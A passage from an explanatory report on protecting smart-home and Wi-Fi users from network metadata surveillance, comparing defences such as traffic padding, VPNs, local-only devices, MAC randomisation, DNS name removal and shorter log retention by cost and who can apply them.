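A VPN adds almost no data, but the internet provider can often separate the merged traffic, and it gives no protection against an observer who can see the traffic leaving its server. Apthorpe and colleagues warn that the lengths of encrypted DNS lookups may reveal the names being looked up, so a careful defence would pad the lookups too.

Blocking smart-home devices from the internet hides them completely from the provider and reduces traffic. But many devices stop working without their maker's server. Apthorpe and colleagues found that these included some that seemed to need only the home network, such as a plug that someone switches on from a phone in the same room. Buyers can look for devices that work locally. Blocking doesn't change what a neighbour can see, because the devices still use the radio.

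Device names in the public DNS are easier to remove. A network's operator can stop copying them there, or publish a fixed name for each address instead. Administrators who find the names useful can keep them in a private directory. A phone's owner can also delete their own name from the device's settings, so that "Brian's iPhone" would have a name shared by many phones.

Deleting logs sooner limits how much of a routine someone can reconstruct, though it does not stop anyone from reading today's log. A week of address logs would show far less than the 180 days Comcast keeps. The drawback is that security staff sometimes discover a break-in months later and need the old records. A building that uses Wi-Fi only to control ventilation can avoid this trade-off by storing head counts without identifiers.

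### Who can apply them

| Defence | Works against | Doesn't work against | Cost | Who can apply it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant-rate sending from the router | Provider, for smart devices | Neighbour | 19 to 104 GB a month | Whoever controls the router |
| Stochastic padding from the router | Provider, in part | Neighbour; hourly counts | Tens of MB a month for three devices, plus a VPN server | Whoever controls the router |
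| PrivacyGuard | Provider, in part | Neighbour; image-based attacks | About 17 GB a month for 21 devices, $3 to $16 for a server | Whoever controls the router |
| Padding built into the device | Provider and neighbour | Wi-Fi sensing | More load on the maker's servers | Device maker |
| VPN | Provider, in part | Neighbour; the VPN company | Almost no data | Whoever controls the router; a guest, for their own phone |
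| Local-only devices | Provider | Neighbour | Lost features | Buyer, if the maker allows it |
| Changing MAC addresses | Strangers who follow a phone between places | Network owner with a login | Almost none | Phone maker; phone's owner |
| No device names in public DNS | Distant strangers | Everyone nearer | Almost none | Network operator; phone's owner, by renaming it |
| Shorter log retention | Later requests for old records | Anyone reading the log now | Less evidence after an attack | Provider or building owner |

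Many of these measures require control of the router, the device or the log. A guest can rename their phone, use a VPN on it or switch to mobile data, but none of these hides the guest from the host's motion sensors or from a router that detects movement. A tenant whose landlord runs the network can connect a second router, which merges the traffic from their devices into one stream, but the landlord can still see when that stream is busy.

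Protecting these people is therefore mostly up to device makers, internet providers and network owners, some of whom also have legal duties towards them. A provider could build padding into the routers it supplies, but that would hide nothing from the provider, which controls the router. Device makers are better placed to hide activity. A door sensor that sent one 200-byte packet every ten seconds, whether or not the door had moved, would use about 52 MB a month and report an opening within ten seconds. The constant sending would drain the sensor's battery faster, and the maker's servers would have to receive all the packets. Apthorpe and colleagues expect few makers to take on the extra load until customers care much more about metadata.
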